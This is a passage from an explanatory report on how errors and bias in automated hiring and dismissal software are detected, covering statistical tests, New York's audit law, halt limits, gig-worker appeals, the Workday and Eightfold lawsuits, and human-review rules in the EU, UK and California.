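A gap like this could be chance if few people applied. Bommasani and colleagues tested for this with the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

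z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. By convention, a z of at least 1.96 counts as statistically significant. With selection rates of 50% and 38%, z reaches 1.96 when each group has about 132 applicants.

With 132 people per group, however, the test will detect a true gap of this size only about half the time, because chance can make the gap in the data smaller than the true one. Detecting it 80% of the time requires about 268 people per group. If 20 women apply each month, reaching that number takes more than a year. An employer that tests each month separately may find no significant difference in any month, even though the tool has been rejecting women at a higher rate all along.

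Pooling several jobs gives larger numbers but can hide the problem.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 540 of 900 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Job B | 180 of 300 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 720 of 1,200 (60%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 0.92 |

Job B has a serious gap, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for it (z of about 3.5), even though the pooled ratio of 0.92 looks fine, as pymetrics' pooled figures did. Pooling several months of data for one job is usually better than pooling data from several jobs.

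The impact ratio is also misleading when nearly everyone passes. If attendance software flags 5% of women and 1% of men for dismissal, it keeps 95% of women and 99% of men, so the impact ratio is 0.96, which is close to parity. But women are five times as likely as men to be flagged for dismissal. Employers should therefore compare how often each group is disciplined or dismissed.

A system can wrongly reject many applicants and still have a perfect ratio if the wrong rejections fall evenly on the groups compared. A low ratio doesn't prove that any particular rejection was wrong, since the groups may differ in relevant experience, but the employer can use it to decide which job to investigate first.

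### Updates, staged launches and halt limits

All these results apply only to the version of the software that was tested. If an update introduces a fault the day after a yearly audit, and the fault causes 60 wrong decisions a month, it can cause about 720 before the next audit.

To catch such a fault, an employer can keep a fixed set of, say, 500 past applications and run them through each new version. It should check every applicant whose result changed as well as the overall pass rate, because the pass rate stays the same if an update rejects 25 people who used to pass and passes 25 who used to fail. Vendor-hosted language models can change without the employer knowing, so it also makes sense to run a smaller set every week.

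The comparison shows only what changed, so it doesn't reveal mistakes that both versions make. The stored applications can also become impossible to rescore. When Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to rescore 1,000 past applicants, they got usable results for only 939, because the company had changed its infrastructure over the years.

A staged launch limits the damage from faults that testing missed. Suppose an employer gives a new system 100 of its 2,000 monthly cases and leaves the rest with the old process. If the new system gets 3% wrong, it makes about three wrong decisions in the first month instead of 60. One person can read all 100 files in about 17 hours. There is a 95% chance that the files contain at least one error, and a 78% chance that she notices one if she misses half of the errors. The employer can also let the new system score every case while the old process still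 decides, and review the cases where the two disagree.

A pilot of 100 cases has only about a 10% chance of including an error that affects one case in a thousand. It can also miss errors that depend on season or place. For example, a June pilot at a well-run warehouse won't test December holiday pay or messy records. Michigan's MiDAS software had trouble with records transferred from the old mainframe, so a pilot limited to new claims would have missed much of the problem.

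After launch, a halt limit can stop the system if its output looks wrong. For example, the employer decides in advance that if the software proposes more than 60 dismissals in a month, none takes effect until somebody has investigated. Michigan had no such limit, or at least none that worked, when the number of suspected frauds rose fivefold.

The right limit depends on how much the monthly number of dismissals normally varies. Suppose a company has an average of 40 justified dismissals a month, and the number varies only by chance. A limit of 60 would then stop the system by mistake about once in 70 years. Real numbers vary more because of seasons and site closures, so false alarms would be more common.

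If a fault adds 30 wrong dismissals a month, the total has about an 87% chance of exceeding 60 in the first month. If it adds ten, the chance is only about 7% each month, so the company would take about 14 months on average to notice and would wrongly dismiss about 140 people in that time. To catch smaller faults sooner, the company could add a second limit, based on confirmed errors, and stop the system whenever two sampled cases turn out to be wrong for the same reason.

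Halt limits react to change, so they don't catch faults that were there from the start. If iTutorGroup's software had rejected older applicants since its first day, those rejections would have been part of the normal rate. Someone also needs the authority to keep the system off while work piles up. Keeping it off is easier for dismissals, where waiting costs some extra wages, than for a hiring round with 10,000 applicants.

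### New York's compulsory audits

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the rules require selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. The rules leave much room for the problems already described. An auditor may pool data from several employers and different types of job, and may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The city sets no standard for statistical significance. If an employer has too little real data, the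 auditor may use test data, for which the city also sets no requirements. Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to act on a bad result, although the ordinary discrimination laws still apply.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole process around it. If managers reject everyone the tool marks red, an audit of the scores alone can miss what happens to applicants.

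For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit reports a perfect ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 16 men and four women, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.25.

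The required audit does not cover age or disability. Even if it did, the law would probably not have applied to an age limit like iTutorGroup's, because a fixed cut-off hardly counts as machine learning or statistical modelling.

Few employers have published audits or notices. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for them from 391 employers, as a job seeker would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

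The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. Many New York employers may have decided in good faith that the law didn't apply to them, like the British employers in the ICO's study who misjudged their own processes. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to avoid such tools altogether.

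An employer whose audit gives a bad result also has a reason not to publish it. Wright and colleagues calculate that the penalty for failing to publish is at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* reports that since December 2025 state law has expressly recognised claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect, even without intent. A published ratio of 0.6 would help a plaintiff in such a case. Published audits are therefore likely to show better results than unpublished ones.

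*Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, is the fullest study of the published audits. The team spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits from 44 reports, published between July 2023 and November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that 96% of the ratios they collected were above 0.8. They had 386 ratios from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If 4% of the ratios are low, that makes about 15, enough for every report to have one. With so many ratios, often for small groups, some will be low by chance, so the 53% doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate.

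Missing data also make the high ratios hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, the auditors didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change a ratio. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants known to be Black and 60% of White applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.83. The race of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were Black, the true ratio would be 0.56 if the tool rejected them all and 1.11 if it selected them all.

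When they applied this method to the audits that gave the necessary numbers, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case that can't hold for every group at once, because the missing applicants can't all belong to every group. When they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits could not have found anything wrong with the system they tested. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in at least one case the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator rather than the system itself.

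The yearly audits also provide little information about updates. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Without version numbers, they often couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool had changed or because different people had applied. Several employers or auditors had overwritten the old report with the new one, deleting the earlier results.

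The city did little to catch any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. The Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in 32 published audits where the city's department had identified one. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

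The Comptroller found problems in the same set of audits, nearly all of which the department had passed, so the department probably misread them. The department had a workbook for such checks and access to the city's technology office, but according to DLA Piper it used neither when deciding whether there was a violation. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the department had received very few complaints and had not checked whether its intake was working. Because three out of four calls were misrouted, nobody could tell from the few complaints whether employers were complying. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

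Other states have so far preferred notices to audits. National Law Review reports that Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell people about such tools but doesn't require audits. Draft rules in Illinois would require employers to give notice within 30 days of adopting a substantially updated system. Employers would therefore have to keep track of updates, but they wouldn't have to test anything.

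In September 2026, New York's department set up a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). The same month it announced a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash, which had allegedly underpaid more than 260,000 delivery workers, paid them late or not paid them at all. DoorDash must set up a system through which workers can send trip data directly to the department, whose analysts can then look for violations.

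This is a much stronger check than a yearly audit because it runs all the time and doesn't rely on the company's own summary. It works for pay because an analyst can calculate what a trip should have earned, but there is no similar calculation for whether a rejected applicant should have got an interview.

### What the British regulator expects

The UK has no equivalent of New York's yearly audit. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, a chapter of its 2026 report on recruitment, holds employers responsible for the tools they use even if someone else built them. It suggests that they ask developers which groups a model was trained on, what bias has been found and how the model was tested for it. The ICO also expects employers to run their own trials and to be open about how accurate their tools are.

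Many of the employers the ICO spoke to said they already did some of this, such as questioning developers, running trials before using a tool, or setting up dashboards and monthly reviews to look for bias. The ICO did not audit the employers, so it is unclear how good these checks were. A monthly review of one job will often cover too few applicants to detect even a large gap between groups. Most of the tools asked for demographic details in an optional question at the end, so British employers are probably missing demographic data, as American ones are.

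DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) tells employers to treat the ICO's report as a strong signal that enforcement may follow. For now, the report only sets expectations, and employers do not have to publish any results.

In one ICO case, an employer's chat-based test marks candidates green, amber or red. A manager can still offer a job to a candidate marked red, but the ICO found no evidence that the employer periodically checked the tool's decisions for accuracy or bias, or counted how often such candidates were hired.

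The employer could get that count from its own records in an afternoon. If managers had hired some of the candidates the tool rated red, the employer could look at how those people were doing. If managers had hired none, either the tool was very good or nobody was reading the red files, and the employer could find out which by interviewing a few of the red-rated candidates.

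## Appeals, complaints and lawsuits as ways of finding errors

An employer that never reviews the cases its software flags may still hear from the people affected. Someone who disputes a decision often has evidence that the software lacked, such as a photo showing that a parcel was delivered. But people don't challenge most wrong decisions, and even when they do, usually no one finds the underlying fault.

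### From a wrong decision to a discovered fault

An objection exposes a fault only if the person learns that software made the decision, suspects that it was wrong, finds somewhere to object and reaches someone who can reverse it. Somebody at the company then has to ask whether the same thing happened to other people. The percentages in the table are invented for illustration. Each is the share of people who complete that step among those who completed the previous one.

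| Step | Rejected applicant | Deactivated driver |
|---|---|---|
| Learns that software decided | 20% | 90% |
| Suspects an error | 10% | 80% |
| Finds a way to object | 30% | 60% |
| Reaches someone able to reverse the decision | 20% | 30% |
| Company looks for a wider fault | 10% | 10% |
| All five steps | 0.012% | 1.3% |

If the company always finds the fault once it looks, the last row gives the discovery probability, q. On average, the company would then wrongly reject about 8,300 applicants before finding a fault in its hiring software, but wrongly deactivate about 77 drivers before finding one in its driver software.

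Because the percentages multiply, raising the lowest ones can increase q the most. Telling every driver that software made the decision would raise q by a ninth, while looking for a wider fault after every successful objection would raise it tenfold, to 13%.

People can object without knowing that software was involved, as Tara Jones did when Amazon underpaid her. But staff are then more likely to treat the complaint as a one-off.

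### What happened to workers who objected

Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) includes a survey of 127 people in Texas who worked for ride-hailing and delivery platforms. Platforms had deactivated 40 of them at least once. A third of those 40 got no explanation, and more than a third couldn't work out how to appeal. Workers generally had to appeal through the app or by e-mailing call-centre staff, who had little authority to overturn the decision. Even so, nearly half of the deactivated workers said the company eventually cleared them of wrongdoing.

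Human Rights Watch interviewed Lucy M., who lost her account with the delivery company Favor in November 2020 for allegedly failing to complete a delivery. She sent pictures and location data showing that she had completed it, and Favor reinstated her a week later. By then she had fallen behind on her rent.

Shipt told Sandra C., one of its delivery workers, that more than 10% of her deliveries were late and that she had to take an online course. Her screenshots showed one late delivery out of more than 60 that month, but taking the course seemed easier than arguing, so she didn't appeal at first. Five days after she finished the course, Shipt deactivated her for not completing it. She had to take it twice more before she got her account back. A company that counted only appeals would have missed the first of these apparent errors.

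Human Rights Watch takes the share of workers cleared as a sign of a high error rate. But nearly half of 40 is fewer than 20 people, and the organisation acknowledges that its sample doesn't represent other workers. The survey may also have missed people who left platform work because their deactivation stood, which would make the share too high. Some deactivations follow accusations of violence or harassment, where a platform can reasonably suspend a driver before investigating. But the share can also miss wrongful deactivations, because a worker who never found the appeal form counts as not cleared. The Human Rights Watch (2025) news release says that Lyft replied with a statement about the flexibility of app-based work, Amazon supplied clarifications, and the other five companies didn't reply.

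Drivers in a New York survey had less success with appeals. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) describes an analysis of nearly 350 responses that the New York Taxi Workers Alliance collected from deactivated drivers. Most had received no warning and could not appeal successfully. Drivers who got their accounts back quickly had less reason to answer a drivers' organisation's survey about deactivation, so this sample may be biased in the opposite direction from the Texan one. Neither survey gives a reversal rate for platform workers in general.

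The companies could calculate what share of appeals succeed, but the figure Uber has offered measures how quickly it resolves them. A spokesperson said that the company resolves 99% of appeals within three days, according to WageIndicator's *Real stories of unfair deactivation*, which also describes a courier whose appeal took several months. An instant refusal would also count as a resolved appeal.

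### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Even an accurate reversal rate would not show how often the original decisions were wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose two platforms each deactivate 1,000 drivers and, on appeal, reverse every wrong decision and no correct ones.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong deactivations | 50 | 400 |
| Appeals by wrongly deactivated drivers | 20 | 20 |
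| Appeals by other drivers | 20 | 20 |
| Reversals | 20 | 20 |
| Reversal rate among appeals | 50% | 50% |
| Error rate among all deactivations | 5% | 40% |
| Wrong deactivations left standing | 30 | 380 |

Each platform received 40 appeals and reversed 20 deactivations. On platform A, 40% of the wrongly deactivated drivers appealed, perhaps because the process was easy to find, compared with only 5% on platform B. If the reversals were right, dividing them by each platform's 1,000 deactivations gives a minimum error rate of 2%, but the true rate could be far higher.

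The reversal rate can also change while the software stays the same. If platform A adds an appeal button and another 180 drivers who were correctly deactivated press it, the reversal rate falls from 50% to 9%. The company could present the drop as improved accuracy, although it would still have made 50 wrong decisions. To learn the error rate, the company has to investigate a random sample of the deactivations that nobody appealed.

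### Unfair deactivation in Australia

Australian platform workers can take their case to the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, which can order a company to restore an account and make up lost pay.

Umair Ayyub's case comes closest to a documented software error. He had made more than 5,800 deliveries for Uber Eats in Canberra. HCAMag's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* reports that he met an 85% performance target after a final warning, but the algorithm removed him anyway. In April 2026 a three-member bench ruled the deactivation unfair and ordered Uber Eats to reactivate him. A person comparing his latest results with the target could have found the problem in minutes.

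Many of the other disputes concern passengers' complaints, and the tribunal asks whether the platform followed an official code on deactivation. In *Sajid Saleem Warraich v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd Trading AS Uber* (2025), the Fair Work Commission found that Uber had not followed the code and ordered it to reactivate the driver. A platform can break the code while being right about what the driver did, so an unfair deactivation isn't always a factual mistake. Drivers also lose some cases. FairWorkMate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026) summarises one in which the commission found that it was not unfair for Uber to deactivate a driver with more than 16,000 trips after reports of substance abuse.

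The published decisions don't give a reliable success rate either, because a company can concede before a ruling. In the Fair Work Commission case *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), Uber restored the driver's account 25 days after he applied, just before it had to file its response. The Commission issued a ruling only because he went on to claim his lost pay.

The commission has apparently numbered these cases in sequence. Hotak's, filed in late April 2025, is number 53 for that year, and the case decided in Fair Work Commission (2026), filed on 30 December, is number 384. This suggests nearly 400 applications in 2025, though it isn't an official count. The share of deactivated drivers who applied can't be calculated without the number of deactivations.

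A successful case can still take months. Uber suspended one driver on 25 November 2025 and reactivated him on 24 July 2026. According to FairWorkMate, the commission ordered the company to pay him A$10,609.53 for lost earnings.

### Mobley v. Workday

Deactivated drivers at least know which company to complain to, but Derek Mobley had to infer that software was involved in his job rejections. He alleges that employers using tools from Workday, which makes human resources software, turned him down for more than 100 jobs. JCA's *Hiring Discrimination Lawsuit Claiming Ageism* reports that he received rejections within minutes or hours of applying, some overnight, and cited this as evidence of automated screening.

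An overnight rejection suggests that nobody read the application. But a simple screening question that automatically rejects applicants could also produce one, and the timing doesn't show that the decision was wrong. Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, had more evidence of an error. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, some of her rejections stated that she didn't meet the job's minimum requirements, although she did.

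Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has disabilities, sued Workday in 2023. He alleges that its tools put people like him at a disadvantage. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the case continue. According to Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire*, she held that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers because its software allegedly performed a task that their own staff would otherwise do.

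In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to sue as a collective, which people must choose to join. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Lin reasoned that the main issue was whether Workday's system disadvantaged people over 40, and that common evidence could settle this regardless of how much weight each employer gave to the system's recommendations. Workday could challenge the collective after the two sides had exchanged evidence. More than 15,000 people have joined, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

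A ruling in June 2026 widened the case. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law should not apply to cases such as a Texan applying for a job in Texas. Lin disagreed because the company allegedly took part in the misconduct "from its California headquarters" (quoted in Miller, 2026, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*). She also kept a claim that the software screens people out through indirect signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment. Lin has not yet decided whether to certify a class action, although ITPro presents the ruling as clearing the way for one.

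The plaintiffs asked for class certification in September 2026. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports their argument that the cost and complexity of the case made individual lawsuits unrealistic. According to lawyers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, the plaintiffs mainly argue that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether it discriminates.

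Workday denies the claims and maintains that its tools consider only job qualifications and that employers make the hiring decisions. On 10 November 2026 it opposed certification and asked Lin to dissolve the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday describes three features, built by two companies and trained on different data, which each customer switches on and configures for itself. It argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that any of these features scored them.

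Applicants can tell little from outside about whether an employer uses the disputed features. By Workday's count, the plaintiffs' declarations describe rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. If that count is right, about four in five of these employers weren't using them.

Workday uses this to suggest that its features made no difference. The inference is weak because everyone who submitted a declaration had been unsuccessful. If employers without the features rejected 90% of applicants and employers with the features rejected 95%, the rejected applicants in both groups would describe the same experience. A fair test would compare all applicants, including the successful ones.

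### Kistler v. Eightfold

In a second lawsuit, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik are trying to get applicants access to the evidence before they have to prove anything. Both applied for jobs through web addresses containing "Eightfold.AI" and never got an interview. Eightfold's software helps employers such as Microsoft and PayPal rank applicants. According to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026), the two women allege that Eightfold scored applicants from 0 to 5, partly on inaccurate or incomplete data from other sources, and that employers often discarded low scorers before anyone looked at their applications.

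The plaintiffs argue that each score is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, like a credit report or background check. They don't claim that the scores were biased. An employer that uses such a report must get the applicant's permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy and a chance to respond. The agency that compiled it must let people dispute errors. Damages for each wilful violation are $100 to $1,000.

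Eightfold disputes the allegations. Its spokesperson said it doesn't scrape social media and relies on information from candidates and employers, according to Jacobs's *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*. In its motion to dismiss, the company argues that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

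The legal question depends largely on who gathers and evaluates the information. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* argues that a company doesn't become a reporting agency by selling a database that its customers fill with personal data. That objection is good if Eightfold's software only processes what an employer puts into it, but much weaker if, as the plaintiffs allege, Eightfold adds outside information and gives the employer its own assessment. The federal consumer finance regulator issued guidance in 2024 that such scores were probably consumer reports, but later withdrew it.

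The case is now in federal court. Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late* reports that the judge cancelled an August hearing and will decide the motion from the written arguments, which the two sides completed on 9 July 2026. The judge had not ruled by October.

If the plaintiffs win, applicants could catch factual errors. For example, if the software recorded an applicant's foreign diploma as "no qualification", the applicant could see the entry and correct it before the employer rejected them. The right to dispute would help much less if the facts were correct but the model gave them the wrong weight, because an applicant who sees a score of 2 out of 5 can't tell whether it should have been 4.

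Suppose notice raised the share of applicants in the illustrative table who know about the software from 20% to 100%, the share who suspect an error from 10% to 20%, and the share who find a way to object from 30% to 90%. The chance that one wrong rejection exposes the fault would rise thirtyfold, to 0.36%. The company would still wrongly reject about 280 people on average before finding it.

### What a court can order, and how long it takes

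An applicant sees only their own rejection, which is not enough to calculate whether the tool treated groups differently. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit can make that calculation if they obtain the scores of everyone who applied during discovery, the stage at which a court can order both sides to hand over evidence. They may also obtain the settings each employer chose and internal messages about known faults.

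Discovery can't produce data that nobody recorded. Workday argues that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age. The only claim with a certified group is about age. The 15,000 people who joined it can give their ages, but measuring a disadvantage also requires the ages of the other applicants.

Litigation is also slow. Judge Lin has scheduled the next hearing in Mobley, on whether people may sue as a group, for 9 March 2027, about four years after Mobley sued. A system that made 60 wrong decisions a month would make 2,880 in that time. The iTutorGroup applicant, by contrast, got her evidence in about a day by changing the birth date on her application.

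Some lawsuits end without revealing anything about the software. Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy (2026), in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI*, cite two recent decisions showing that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without a court deciding whether the employer used AI. There are also few lawsuits, which experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* attribute partly to applicants not knowing that employers use such software.

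### Turning a complaint into detection

An employer can learn much more from complaints, and much sooner, if it gives people a specific reason for each decision. Lucy M. could send the right evidence because Favor had accused her of failing to complete a delivery. Stephen Normandin, the Amazon Flex driver, learned only that his standing had dropped too low. A useful reason identifies the record and the rule, for example "absent without leave on 3, 4 and 5 June". A learned model's score is harder to explain this way, but the employer can at least show the applicant the facts the model used.

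The employer also needs a deadline for its answer, because a driver without an account loses income every day. If nobody's safety is at stake, it can leave the account open until it has decided. A short deadline on its own may just produce quick refusals, so somebody should recheck a random sample of them.

An appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision and so has less reason to defend it. Like any reviewer, that person also needs the authority to change the decision and evidence that the software didn't use. Amazon rejected Normandin's appeal without addressing the locked gates he had described.

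After every reversal, the employer should find out what caused the error and search for other people it affected. Shipt could have looked for everyone who had finished the course but was still listed in its system as not having finished it. If all 50 wrong deactivations on platform A came from one fault, a search after the first reversal could have found the other 49 drivers, including the 30 who never appealed. Such a search works only if the company has kept the data behind each decision.

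When a judge threw out the fraud finding against Robert Kester, Michigan's unemployment agency could have searched for other people whom MiDAS had accused of hiding information they had reported.

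## What the law requires a person to review

Most laws require a person to consider one case at a time, either before the decision takes effect or after the worker objects. Some also require people to supervise the software while it runs. Few require an employer to search for other people affected by the same error, as Michigan's agency could have done after the Kester ruling.

| Review point | Rule | Decisions it covers | Applies from |
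|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 (EU) | Any decision with significant effects that software makes alone | May 2018 |
| Before the decision | SB 947 (California) | Discipline and dismissal of employees | 1 July 2027 |
| Before, during and after | Platform Work Directive (EU) | Decisions about people who work through apps | 2 December 2026, through national laws |
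| During operation | AI Act (EU) | Hiring, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and evaluation that involve AI | 2 December 2027 |
| After an objection | Articles 22A to 22D (UK) | Any decision with significant effects that software makes alone | 5 February 2026 |
| After an objection | Privacy rules on automated decisions (California) | Hiring, pay, promotion, suspension and dismissal by software alone | 1 January 2027 |

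### Before a decision takes effect

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has the broadest rule. Its Article 22 bars employers from letting software alone make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, and its preamble gives automated recruitment as an example. The ban does not apply if the person explicitly consents, a law authorises the decision, or the decision is necessary for a contract with that person.

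The contract exception could apply to large hiring rounds. Joint 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities give the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and may need fully automated sifting to produce a shortlist. On that reading, the duty to have a person review an application before the decision is weakest in the largest hiring rounds, where recruiters are also least likely to notice a wrong rejection.

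Article 22 can still apply when a company buys the score from another company. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a low score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there could be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the agency would deny making a decision and the lender wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

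A vendor that scores job applicants may be in the same position. The court didn't say how strongly a decision must draw on the score, but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. An employer that rejects nearly everyone below a vendor's pass mark looks similar, while one that interviews a third of those applicants is harder to classify.

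The EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter for people who work through apps. Only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, with no exception for consent or contracts. About 43 million people in the EU do such work, which now includes cleaning, care work and translation, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The definition will probably also cover some businesses that few people would call platforms, such as online marketplaces for freelancers, according to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*.

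The directive doesn't bind companies in a country until that country has written it into national law. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by late November 2026, and that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. Lithuania had also done so by the 2 December deadline, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). A courier in Berlin who loses an account this month can rely on the GDPR, but not yet on the directive's stricter rule.

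Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system for discipline or dismissal decisions. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output for such a decision, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

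National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example that closely resembles the false no-shows at Amazon. Software reads an employee's timecards and flags chronic absence. A reviewer opens the employee's file and finds that the employee is on protected leave, so the employer has to drop the matter.

The statute lets the reviewer corroborate the output with either the data "used to produce" it or other information, such as personnel files or witness interviews, so the reviewer doesn't have to open the personnel file. A manager who checks only the timecards the software used will find the same missing days and confirm the dismissal. This check can catch a wrong conclusion drawn from correct data, but not a wrong or missing record.

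An earlier version of the bill would probably have closed this gap. It required the reviewer to investigate independently, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature, and it also covered the deactivation of platform workers. Across the versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), lawmakers replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed both deactivation and the worker's own right to sue. The enacted text still mentions a "deactivation decision" once, in a clause about the burden of proof, apparently by oversight. SB 947 therefore does not protect delivery drivers like Stephen Normandin as long as the law treats them as contractors.

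The penalty is $500 per violation. If checking a dismissal costs $20, an employer that cares only about the fine saves money on average by skipping the check whenever the chance of being fined is below 4%. But one dismissal may involve more than one violation, and public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) says workers may also try to enforce the law through an older California statute that lets employees claim penalties for labour code violations. It also says litigation is likely over the meaning of "primarily", which SB 947 doesn't define.

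The burden of proof may matter more than the fine. Once somebody shows that the employer used such a system for a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. That will be difficult without records of its reviews.

### How authorities recognise a token review

Under any of these laws, an employer can claim that a decision was human because a manager clicked "approve". The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this defence in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and staff in a specialist risk team had made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this account in 2021.

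The appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that its staff's part in deactivating the drivers was much more than symbolic. Uber hadn't made clear what qualifications and knowledge the staff had, and nobody had discussed the accusation with the drivers before deactivating them. In a parallel ruling, the court required Uber to tell drivers more about the automated decisions behind ride allocation and fares.

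Uber had to prove its case, which mattered a good deal because a driver can't know how long anyone spent reviewing his file. A rule that made him prove the review was a sham would rarely help him.

The Dutch data protection authority reached a similar conclusion about a larger group. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 without meaningful human involvement, according to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026). The investigation began with complaints from 171 drivers in France.

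According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the regulator found that Uber's software sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings. Uber, which has appealed, says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and drivers suspended for suspected fraud, and it doesn't show how many of the 126 deactivations were justified.

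The authority set the fine as a share of Uber's turnover, 1.85% by the calculation in IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026). At California's $500 per violation, a fine of the same amount would require about 1.9 million violations.

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO's draft guidance from March 2026 on automated decision-making (ADM), adds detail to the ICO's test for a real review. The reviewer also needs training in the system's limitations and has to consider every case. Spot checks don't count, because some people's cases would go unread. The employer should also record how the reviewer was involved.

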